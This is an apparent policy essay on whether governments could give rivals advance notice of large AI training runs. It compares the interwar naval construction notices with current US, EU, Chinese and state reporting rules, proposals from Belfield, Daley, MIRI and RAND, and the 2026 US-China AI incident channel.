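The *Bismarck* strengthens the argument because the notice of its construction did reassure part of a wary navy. The officers who accepted the German dimensions wrongly concluded that the ship was a threat to Russia rather than to their own country.

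By contrast, Maiolo (1998), in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933-1939*, rejects the older picture of a British navy in decline and retreat. He argues that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval agreements with Hitler was far more rational than earlier historians had allowed. One could defend the notices on this basis. Britain could learn from even a false German notice how many large ships to expect, their type and roughly what guns they would carry. This helped because Britain was slowly rearming and needed to plan. Hoffman's findings on Japan offer some support. He found no sign that the extra weight in Japan's cruisers changed the outcome of any battle, since training, tactics and air power mattered more. If that is right, a rival could work with figures that were somewhat wrong.

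Japan's refusal is this side's best evidence, because the silence did not reassure the United States. Hull could not prove that the large ships existed, yet he treated the refusal as enough reason to build bigger American ones. *Details Refused*, in Papers Past, summarizes a *New York Times* report that officials in Washington saw the refusal as a challenge to a "blue sky" building race. According to another Papers Past report, by January 1939 the United States was planning two more battleships, with thicker armor, in response to the large ships Japan was reported to have.

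But an honest notice would not have calmed them either. The rumors of 1938 put the new Japanese battleships at about 45,000 tons, but they were actually more than 60,000 tons, with larger guns than any American ship carried. A truthful notice would have helped American designers a great deal and frightened American politicians. Japan understood this, which is why it kept quiet. Of Duff Cooper's two dangers, suspicion and surprise, notice could have prevented only surprise, because the American suspicion was correct.

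Costlow's view is therefore more convincing on reassurance, since an accurate notice did not make a hostile rival less afraid in any of these cases. The case that notices help governments plan is stronger, though there was little time to test the system. Hitler renounced Germany's naval agreements with Britain in April 1939, 21 months after the two countries signed the one that required four months' notice. Britain suspended its obligations under the 1936 treaty when war broke out that September, as the treaty allowed. A battleship took three years or more to build, and none begun after the rules took effect was finished before the war began, so no government could compare a finished battleship with its advance notice.

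## What AI developers already report to their own governments

A government that wanted to warn a rival about a training run would first have to hear about the run from the company. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, China and two American states have made rules about what AI developers report. The US federal rules of 2023 came closest to the interwar notices of warship construction, and they lasted less than fifteen months.

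### Reports before training

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe "ongoing or planned" training, say who held the finished model's parameters, and explain how they protected the training and the parameters from theft and sabotage. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous abilities or flaws. The order listed biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the manipulation of events, and models that copy themselves as areas of concern.

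Separately, anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained anything on it. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips. At half that speed, such a cluster would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days.

The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These rules would have given Washington notice of some foreign runs without any foreign government's cooperation, though not of runs on a rival's own machines.

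The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the relevant companies on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would email the department a list of the training runs above 10^26 operations and the large computing clusters that it planned for the next six months. The department would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The naval treaty of 1936 also called for a short program first and the particulars later. Unlike the treaty, the proposed rule had no waiting period, so a company could start training the day after it sent the email.

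The amount of warning depended on how early the company planned the run. If it had long intended to start on 1 October, it would have reported the run on 15 April, five and a half months ahead. If it decided in late April to start in June, it would not have had to report the run until 15 July, after it had begun. Any run planned at least six months in advance would have been reported between three and six months before it started, which compares well with the navies' four months.

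Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to defense. Under the act, the government must keep the answers confidential unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense.

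President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Commerce had not finalized the rule, which never took effect.

The European Union's AI Act has survived, and it can require notice before training ends or even before it begins. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). The paper favors compute as the first filter partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

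Article 52 of the act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the act, companies allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training is complete whether they will meet the threshold. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission asks providers to estimate the computing power they will use before the main run begins. A company that approved a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, to begin on 1 June, would therefore have to notify the Commission by 15 March. A company that made the same decision a week before starting could lawfully notify the Commission as late as a week after the run began.

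The notice must show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission publishes a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk, but must protect trade secrets. The duties began in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

The act applies only to models that companies put on the European market. It would not cover a model trained and offered only in China, as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so the Commission could receive far more notices than a government watching for a few exceptional runs would want to read.

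### Reports at release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers as soon as they start training a model that they intend to take past the 10^26 threshold, but they do not have to announce the run. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, with basic facts such as its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

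Those larger developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This could give the state some information about a powerful unreleased model. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

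Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, the act closely resembles the California law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive reports. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires developers to report the planned date or size of a training run.

The federal government has opposed state AI laws in general. In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump complained that these laws make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and sometimes regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws remain in force unless a court challenge succeeds or Congress overrides them.

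China's rules depend on the service a company offers, not on the computation used to train the model. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice companies do this before launch, describing their training data and showing how they tested and filtered the model's answers. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have passed. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls this a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may generate.

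The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore complete the country's largest training run to date without filing anything, provided it kept the model for internal use. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that listed training compute among the criteria for identifying "critical AI", but the draft did not become law.

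In June 2026 the United States returned to federal reporting, but at a much later stage in a model's development. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to let the government examine powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to attack or defend computer systems. Developers can ask about a model still under development, but officials cannot run these tests before a model exists.

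The order sets a maximum review period but no minimum. A developer may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it gives the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer may decline, because participation is voluntary and the order disclaims any power to require a license. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers stayed out or the review was too short to find the risks.

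The government has kept most of the details secret. It finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House planned to share the framework only with selected companies. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government told the group it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

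Even the reason for this secrecy is unclear. The Next Web reported in August that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Yet the government now cites several exemptions for the seven-page document, including the one for classified national-security information.

Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that refused. That reading is reasonable, though the think tank often opposes the administration.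 But both interventions concerned access to models that the companies had already trained, and a government with great power over releases can still learn late that a training run has taken place.

Six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Their companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the results go to an independent committee of each company's board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements.

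### What a company could disclose before training

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, lists in detail what a company could usefully report before a training run. The paper starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included most of the leading American developers and Zhipu AI, a Chinese company. They promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, and to be open about how they did so unless disclosure would create disproportionate risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They would still share more detail with trusted recipients, including their home governments.

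The commitments do not specify which facts developers should make public and which they should give only to governments. Belfield proposes eight kinds of information and discusses who might receive each.

| Information | How a government could use it | Who Belfield thinks could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Schedule safety tests and cyber defense | Undecided: the public benefit is large, but rivals could infer release dates |
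| Expected compute in FLOP | See whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Undecided: the figure reveals costs and likely performance |
| Description of the training data | Judge whether the model may have dangerous biological abilities | Undecided: companies treat their datasets as valuable secrets |
| Expected capabilities and risk level | Prepare for new risks | Undecided, for the same commercial reasons as compute |
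| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Check that the company is watching for surprises | The public, without details that would expose weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and capacity of the cluster | Confirm that no large run is happening without its knowledge | The public where safe, otherwise the government |
| Physical, staff and computer security | Help protect the run from spies and saboteurs | Details for the government, a general assurance for the public |
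| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Judge whether the testing is adequate | The public, since companies usually publish this later anyway |

For the first four items, which matter most to a rival state, Belfield says only that someone must weigh the costs and benefits. He is firmer about security. He says a company could tell the public that its protections meet its commitments, and tell its government which of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND it has reached.

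Belfield expects companies to object that reporting is a burden. He answers that they already have all the information, because nobody starts such an expensive project without knowing when, where and how it will run. This is convincing for dates, chips and buildings but less so for expected capabilities, and he concedes that training can produce surprises. Plans also change, and if companies had to correct every notice, that would take more work than sending the first one. Under the Commerce draft, companies would have sent updates once a quarter, which would have limited that work.

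He accepts that competitors could respond to an announced date by bringing forward their own releases. Telling only the government would avoid this. He also argues that disclosure to the public or a government should not raise antitrust concerns, whereas a private exchange among a few competitors might. Confidential notice to a home government would therefore answer most commercial objections, but a company might worry more if that government then passed the notice to Beijing or Washington.

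Belfield doubts that keeping a cluster's location secret will protect it for long. He argues that a cluster drawing a gigawatt makes economic sense only for frontier training, so its purpose will be increasingly obvious, and that satellites can often see its power supply. The point about satellites is stronger than the one about purpose. Kumar and Manning assumed that 60 percent of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 would go to uses other than training released models, such as serving customers and running experiments, rising to 70 percent in 2027. A company with that much other work can use a very large cluster for it between training runs.

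Several of the eight items also help a government check the others. Larger runs and larger datasets usually produce more capable models, so officials would have reason to question a company that announced a huge run but modest expected abilities. The cluster's capacity and the run's dates limit the total computation. If a company reserved 100,000 H100s for 90 days but announced a run of 10^26 FLOP, officials could calculate that the chips were capable of nearly four times as much in that period. A dishonest company would have to make its false figures consistent with each other, as Germany did with the *Bismarck*'s weight and draft.

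### What a government could pass on

By December 2026, among the schemes described here, only the EU's still required notice that could come before training.

| Scheme | When the government first hears | Who receives the information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14110 and draft rule | Before training, if the company plans early enough | Commerce Department, in confidence | Order rescinded, rule never finalized |
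| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of the company knowing it will pass 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, which publishes a list of models | In force |
| California | By release, with regular reports on internal risks | The public, and a state office in confidence | In force |
| New York | By release | The public and a state office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| China | Before a public service launches | Cyberspace Administration, which lists approved services | In force |
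| US order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies, in confidence | Voluntary, text unpublished |

The Commission therefore has a clearer legal right than the American government to early notice of an American company's run, if the company plans to sell the model in Europe. American officials may learn of large runs anyway, since they talk regularly with the main developers, and the Chinese government may have informal sources of its own. But companies can legally leave things out of these conversations. An American president who promised China four months' notice of every large run would need a new law, or a new order under the Defense Production Act, to be sure of having the information.

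The president would also need permission to share the information. The Defense Production Act allows disclosure when secrecy would harm national defense, and a president could argue that an agreement with China met that test. The terms of the 2026 framework are harder to judge. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. British ministers faced fewer such doubts in 1937, because Parliament gave them the power to collect particulars from shipbuilders specifically to send abroad.

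## Proposals for telling rival states about AI development

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to alert each other to AI incidents. The agreement does not cover planned training runs. Since 2023, researchers have suggested broader exchanges of information, from voluntary descriptions of finished models to a treaty requiring states to report a training run before it starts.

### Voluntary measures from 2023

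Participants in a 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory looked for steps that rivals could take without a treaty. Shoker and colleagues give practical reasons for starting with voluntary measures. Such a measure needs few parties, so governments spend less time bargaining over it. They also stake less credibility on it and can easily change or drop it. If it works, it can become a formal rule.

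The system card reveals more about a particular model than any other measure on the workshop's list. In it, the developer describes the model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red-teaming. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, so foreign governments can read it, but outsiders have trouble checking it. According to the proceedings, adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. The card also comes too late for a rival that wants time to prepare, because the model already exists. Its closest naval equivalent is the notice that governments had to send within a month of completing a ship.

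The participants also suggested a database of international-security incidents involving large models. They thought an incident might be the discovery of a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, or a case of large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. They did not settle which events would count, why a state would report them, or how it could report accurately without exposing trade secrets and users' private data. A broad definition would bring incident sharing closer to advance notice. If new abilities counted, a government might have to tell its rivals about a model before its developer released it, though it would not have to tell them anything before training.

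The list also included hotlines, although one had failed a few months earlier. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought the military saw this kind of transparency as a disadvantage. Another attributed the refusal to Chinese officials' reluctance to be held responsible for a mistake. A routine notice might ease that fear of blame, because it would be due on a fixed date and nobody would have to decide during a crisis whether to send it. It would not help if the military preferred secrecy.

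Advance notice of training runs is probably missing from the list because it would reveal too much about performance. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are reluctant to sign security agreements that expose their capabilities. They suggest that rivals could still share safety findings and keep the rest secret, because safety research is largely separate from performance research. The date and size of the next large run are among the details rivals would keep secret.

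### Declaring large runs in advance

The proposal closest to the naval notices is a pact that Daley imagined in August 2026, under which the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance and ban undeclared ones. He offers it as a deliberately demanding test case for thinking about verification, so he leaves out some terms that negotiators would need, including the threshold for declaring a run, the length of notice and what a declaration must contain.

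He says more about checking, and proposes national laws requiring AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records of chip use that they could not secretly alter. The joint secretariat would see only a narrow selection of these records, but could ask for controlled access to more if the evidence suggested a breach. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and how to respond, for example by tightening inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. Part III of the 1936 naval treaty had no secretariat or agreed penalties, though a government that caught another cheating could protest, consult and build more ships.

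Daley wants the monitors to receive evidence during training. He argues that if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they gain information but no warning. A battleship took three years or more to build, so a government that learned of an unannounced keel six months late could still respond before the ship was ready. A large training run can finish in less than seven weeks, so a monitor who learns of it six months late will find a completed model.

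A pact between two countries would also leave out training runs elsewhere. Daley acknowledges that a real arrangement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. Chinese companies already rent computing power in data centers abroad, a practice the U.S. Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China had to declare only the runs on its own territory, a Chinese company could train a large model in a third country without triggering a notice. Extending the duty to Chinese companies' runs abroad would formally close this gap, but Beijing would then depend on the company or the foreign host for its information.

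### Reports to an international agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a much more detailed text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Article IV, described earlier, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require states to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they start. The reports would go to a new International Superintelligence Agency.

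The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other process that optimizes a model's parameters, so a developer could not avoid reporting a run by calling it an adjustment to an existing model. The agency would also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer might make during the run, and the developer would report each change when it was made. The naval rule was looser, since a government that altered a ship after laying the keel could wait until the following January to report the change.

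States would have to declare their chips as well as their runs. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would give the agency a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days.

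At half its theoretical speed, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that may go unregistered, would need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where reporting begins, and about four years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Its owner could therefore carry out a small reportable run in secret but would have to wait years to complete a forbidden one. To stop owners from combining small clusters, the draft forbids them to network or group unregistered chips beyond the limit.

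The agency would also receive at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips within a country or across a border, and it could send someone to watch. It would therefore learn of a foreign purchase before delivery, possibly months before the buyer could train anything on the chips. In an emergency, the state could move the chips first and report afterward.

Rival governments would not receive these reports directly, but they could question one another. A state with a concern about another's compliance would notify that state and the agency. The other state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the first state could request an inspection, which would need a majority vote of a 15-member council. The United States and China would each have a seat, but neither could veto an inspection. The inspected state would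 have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

The draft's procedure for questions would suit an agreement on notice, because it would give a worried government a quick and recognized way to ask for an explanation. Its thresholds would not suit one, because any run large enough to alarm a rival would be illegal, and the reports would cover only runs that hardly matter to the balance between states. The draft would have outlawed training all of the roughly 30 models that Kumar and Manning counted in 2025.

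Negotiators who want advance notice without a halt could use the draft's register and reporting procedure but raise the threshold and drop the ban. MIRI does not recommend this compromise. In a note to the draft, it accepts that some governments may prefer smaller steps that only keep a later halt possible, and says its technical governance team is working on proposals for that case.

### Declaring who owns compute and how they use it

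A state could also declare its computing clusters without describing the models it trains on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, distinguishes between declaring who owns large amounts of compute and declaring how the owners use it. It counts a cluster as large if it has the power of thousands of high-end chips, even if one owner has spread those chips over many sites. Companies would make their declarations in confidence to a verifier, which could be a government body or an independent organization.

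Declarations of use would be extremely sensitive because they would include the training code, the data and the finished model's parameters, which a competitor could exploit at once. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that verifiers examine this material only through secure hardware that releases only a little information, such as whether the model complies with the agreed rules. This hardware does not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust.

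Ownership of data centers is easier to disclose because a list of them does not help a competitor build a better model. An enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. Deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk.

An ownership list describes existing machines, and a declaration of use mostly describes computation that has already taken place, so neither gives advance notice of a training run. But a rival could learn something about future runs from an ownership list, especially if states had to add clusters before switching them on. Suppose a government announced that a cluster of 200,000 H100s would open on 1 March. At half their peak speed, the chips could complete 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, so a rival would know that the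 cluster could not finish a run of that size before late June. The rival would not know whether the owner intended to train a model or serve customers.

The 1936 treaty required states to report details of their ships but not to list their slipways. Slipways were visible and could hold only one large ship at a time, so a list would have added little. For AI, states may find it easier to agree to list their clusters than to give notice of training runs. A short notice giving the date and total computation of a run would reveal more than a list of clusters, but far less than the code and parameters that Baker and colleagues want verifiers to examine.

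### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Governments have so far chosen a much smaller exchange. In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to a spokesman for China's commerce ministry in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). On 20 September, after talks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism". It was for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), so it differed from the naval system despite the similar name. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

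President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly in wording. The White House referred to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement used "AI". The White House expected the dialogue's next meeting by November, and China expected it in November.

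China's foreign ministry said that the Chinese and US militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

The channel covers incidents, not planned training runs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The 2023 workshop had left the same questions open.

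Bessent described the plans more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries and the channel would let them alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology, according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

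An exchange of testing practices would not tell either country when a model was coming or how powerful it would be. American officials could, for example, explain how they test a model's hacking ability without giving China any model's score. Common tests would still make later notices more useful, because each country could understand a statement that the other's new model had passed a certain level of hacking ability. Without common tests, such a statement would be as hard to interpret as a warship's displacement given in a unit that only its builder used.

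Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own, as AsiaOne reported. This promise covers the use of AI in war, so a country could keep it while training any model in secret.

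The two governments were still far from exchanging plans. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel would also cover planned training runs. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

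### Whether talks would turn into limits

The R Street Institute supports talks and crisis channels but fears that continued talks could gradually produce binding limits. It cites two cases in which, it argues, productive talks led to an agreement that constrained only the countries willing to honor it. Japan openly left the naval treaties and built what it wanted, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly developed the banned weapons on a huge scale.

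Japan's case is weaker evidence than the Soviet one. Japan withdrew openly, and the other powers later raised their own battleship limit in response. R Street is right that they lost time, since Britain had already begun battleships designed for the old limit. But the limits on ships caused that delay, and notices would not have. The naval powers also moved in the opposite direction from the one R Street fears, starting with strict limits on tonnage in 1922 and ending in 1936, when they could agree on little more than the size of individual ships and advance notice.

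The fear that notice will lead to limits still has some basis in the proposals for AI. Shoker and colleagues see it as an advantage that a voluntary measure can become a formal rule, which is what R Street wants to avoid. In MIRI's draft, the report on a training run is also an application for permission. A government that opposed limits could reasonably suspect that some supporters of notice see it as a first step toward them.

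Negotiators could address this suspicion in the agreement itself. The 1936 treaty included a statement that it set no precedent, and an AI agreement could similarly include a statement that a duty to announce runs implied no limit on their size. Such a clause could not stop a later government from negotiating limits, but it would prevent the other side from claiming that the government had already accepted them in principle.

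R Street also objects to the choice of negotiators. It says that China sent foreign-ministry diplomats without technical expertise when the Biden administration opened talks on AI, and that the Trump administration then repeated the mistake by putting the Treasury in charge. The objection would matter more for notices than for a hotline, because diplomats can agree to a hotline without engineers but need their help to decide how to count the computation in a training run that a company pauses, restarts or divides among several sites.

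The case for talking anyway rests partly on the failed hotline call of 2023, which went unanswered even though the line was in place. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that regular meetings between officials could make relations more durable than the personal diplomacy of two leaders could. He was speaking about the relationship as a whole, but his point applies well to AI, because the same officials would have to handle both incident reports and notices of training runs.

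These arguments are stronger than R Street's warning about drift, at least for the talks now under way. The incident channel places no limits on anyone, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A duty to announce training runs would require a separate agreement, which either government could refuse. The talks are more likely to disappoint by continuing for years without reaching the subject of planned runs.

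### The 1936 clauses and their AI counterparts

Most clauses of the 1936 system have at least a partial counterpart in the AI proposals, usually in MIRI's draft, but two have none. No proposal discussed here would have states exchange a yearly program of intended runs. The Commerce Department's abandoned rule of 2024 came close by asking companies for their plans for the next six months, but the American government would have kept the answers to itself. A yearly program would be valuable to a rival, and companies would hate to provide it, because it would show the pace of development, while a notice of one run shows only the next step.

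The other gap is that neither proposal requires hosts to name their foreign customers. Under the 1936 treaty, a country whose shipyards built a warship for a foreign navy had to report the contract. MIRI and Daley would both place duties on the country or company that hosts the chips, so their rules might cover a run for a foreign customer without identifying that customer. A rival could then mistake a Chinese company's run in a third country for a local project.

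| 1936 clause | What it required | Nearest AI proposal | Does it fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual program | Number of ships planned in each category, by the end of April | None; the draft treaty's register lists clusters, not planned runs | Not filled |
| Ship particulars | Fifteen details of each ship, at least four months before keel-laying | Draft treaty: training code and estimated FLOP before the run; Daley: a declaration before each large run | Partly: the draft covers only small runs, and Daley does not specify the details |
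| Standstill | No keel-laying until four months after the other parties received the notice | Draft treaty: 30 days for the agency to respond, which it may extend | Partly: the agency may also refuse the run |
| Purchases | Declaration with the annual program, then a four-month wait | Draft treaty: 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips | Partly: it covers chips, not finished models |
| Building for foreigners | Prompt report of the contract date, with particulars to follow | None that identifies the foreign customer | Not filled |
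| Conversion | Four months' notice before a finished ship changed category | Draft treaty: advance report of post-training between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and a ban above that | Partly: no notice when a cluster switches from serving customers to training |
| Confidentiality | Recipients kept the information secret until the sender published it | Draft treaty: the agency keeps reports secret unless it finds a violation; Baker and colleagues: secure hardware that releases only limited results | Filled, but rivals learn much less than navies did |

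## Which event and which measure should trigger a notice

The naval treaty of 1936 timed its notices by keel-laying and used standard displacement as the main measure of a ship. An AI agreement needs an event that both governments can date without dispute and a measure that lets a rival estimate how large an advance to expect. The start of the main training run is the best candidate for the event. FLOP is still the most practical measure, but figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 suggest it is a poorer guide to what a model can do than governments assumed when they wrote it into law.

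### From the chip order to the release

A government could require a notice at several points in a model's development. Suppose a company orders 100,000 chips on 1 January 2027, has them running by October, trains a model in November and post-trains it in December. Its staff start using the model in January 2028, and customers get it in April. Real schedules vary a good deal, but these dates give a sense of how much warning each event leaves.

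| Event | Date in the example | Warning before first internal use | How easily both sides could date it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering chips | 1 January 2027 | 12 months | Easily, from the contract |
| Opening the data center | 1 October 2027 | 3 months | With difficulty, since operators add chips in stages |
| Starting the main run | 1 November 2027 | 2 months | Fairly easily, once they agree what counts as a new run |
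| Starting post-training | 1 December 2027 | 1 month | With difficulty, since developers do it repeatedly |
| First internal use | 1 January 2028 | None | With difficulty, since staff test unfinished versions |
| Release | 1 April 2028 | None (3 months late) | Easily, since it is public |

A chip order gives the earliest warning of a training run but the least information about it. The buyer may want the chips to serve customers rather than train a model, or may not have planned a model yet. Other companies may rent chips and never place an order. An order for naval guns was a similarly vague signal.

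A notice that a data center has opened would need a definition of "opened", such as the day when the installed chips first exceed a certain total speed. It would also be given only once, so the rival would not be told about individual training runs, and the same 100,000 chips could complete about a dozen runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

The start of the main run, which developers call pretraining, is closer to a keel-laying. The company has to commit most of a cluster to one job for weeks, and its software records when the job begins. Deciding what counts as a new run is harder. In the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining existing models. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is the earlier Fable 5.0 with more training. If he is right, a rule that covered only new models would have missed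 that training. Negotiators could address this by requiring a new notice each time the total computation used to train a set of parameters passes another agreed threshold.

Anthropic recently gave the public something like such a notice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts the new start in January. A reader in Beijing would have learned the month but not the size of the run. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend the time on post-training, as it might have done anyway. The company's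 chips could therefore still be in use while the main run is delayed.

Post-training is a poor trigger by itself because it happens so often. Heim and Koessler point out that developers repeat it many times on the same model, and that other companies that build on the model do it too. A notice for each round would overwhelm the recipient. But a rule that ignored post-training would miss some large jumps in ability, so a sensible agreement would require notice only for unusually large rounds of post-training.

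First internal use matters most to a government that worries about AI speeding up AI research, because developers can use a model to help develop its successors long before they sell it. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic published a chart of its models' progress on 4 December in which the last three points were unreleased internal models dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, so a rival that relied on release notices would have underestimated the company.

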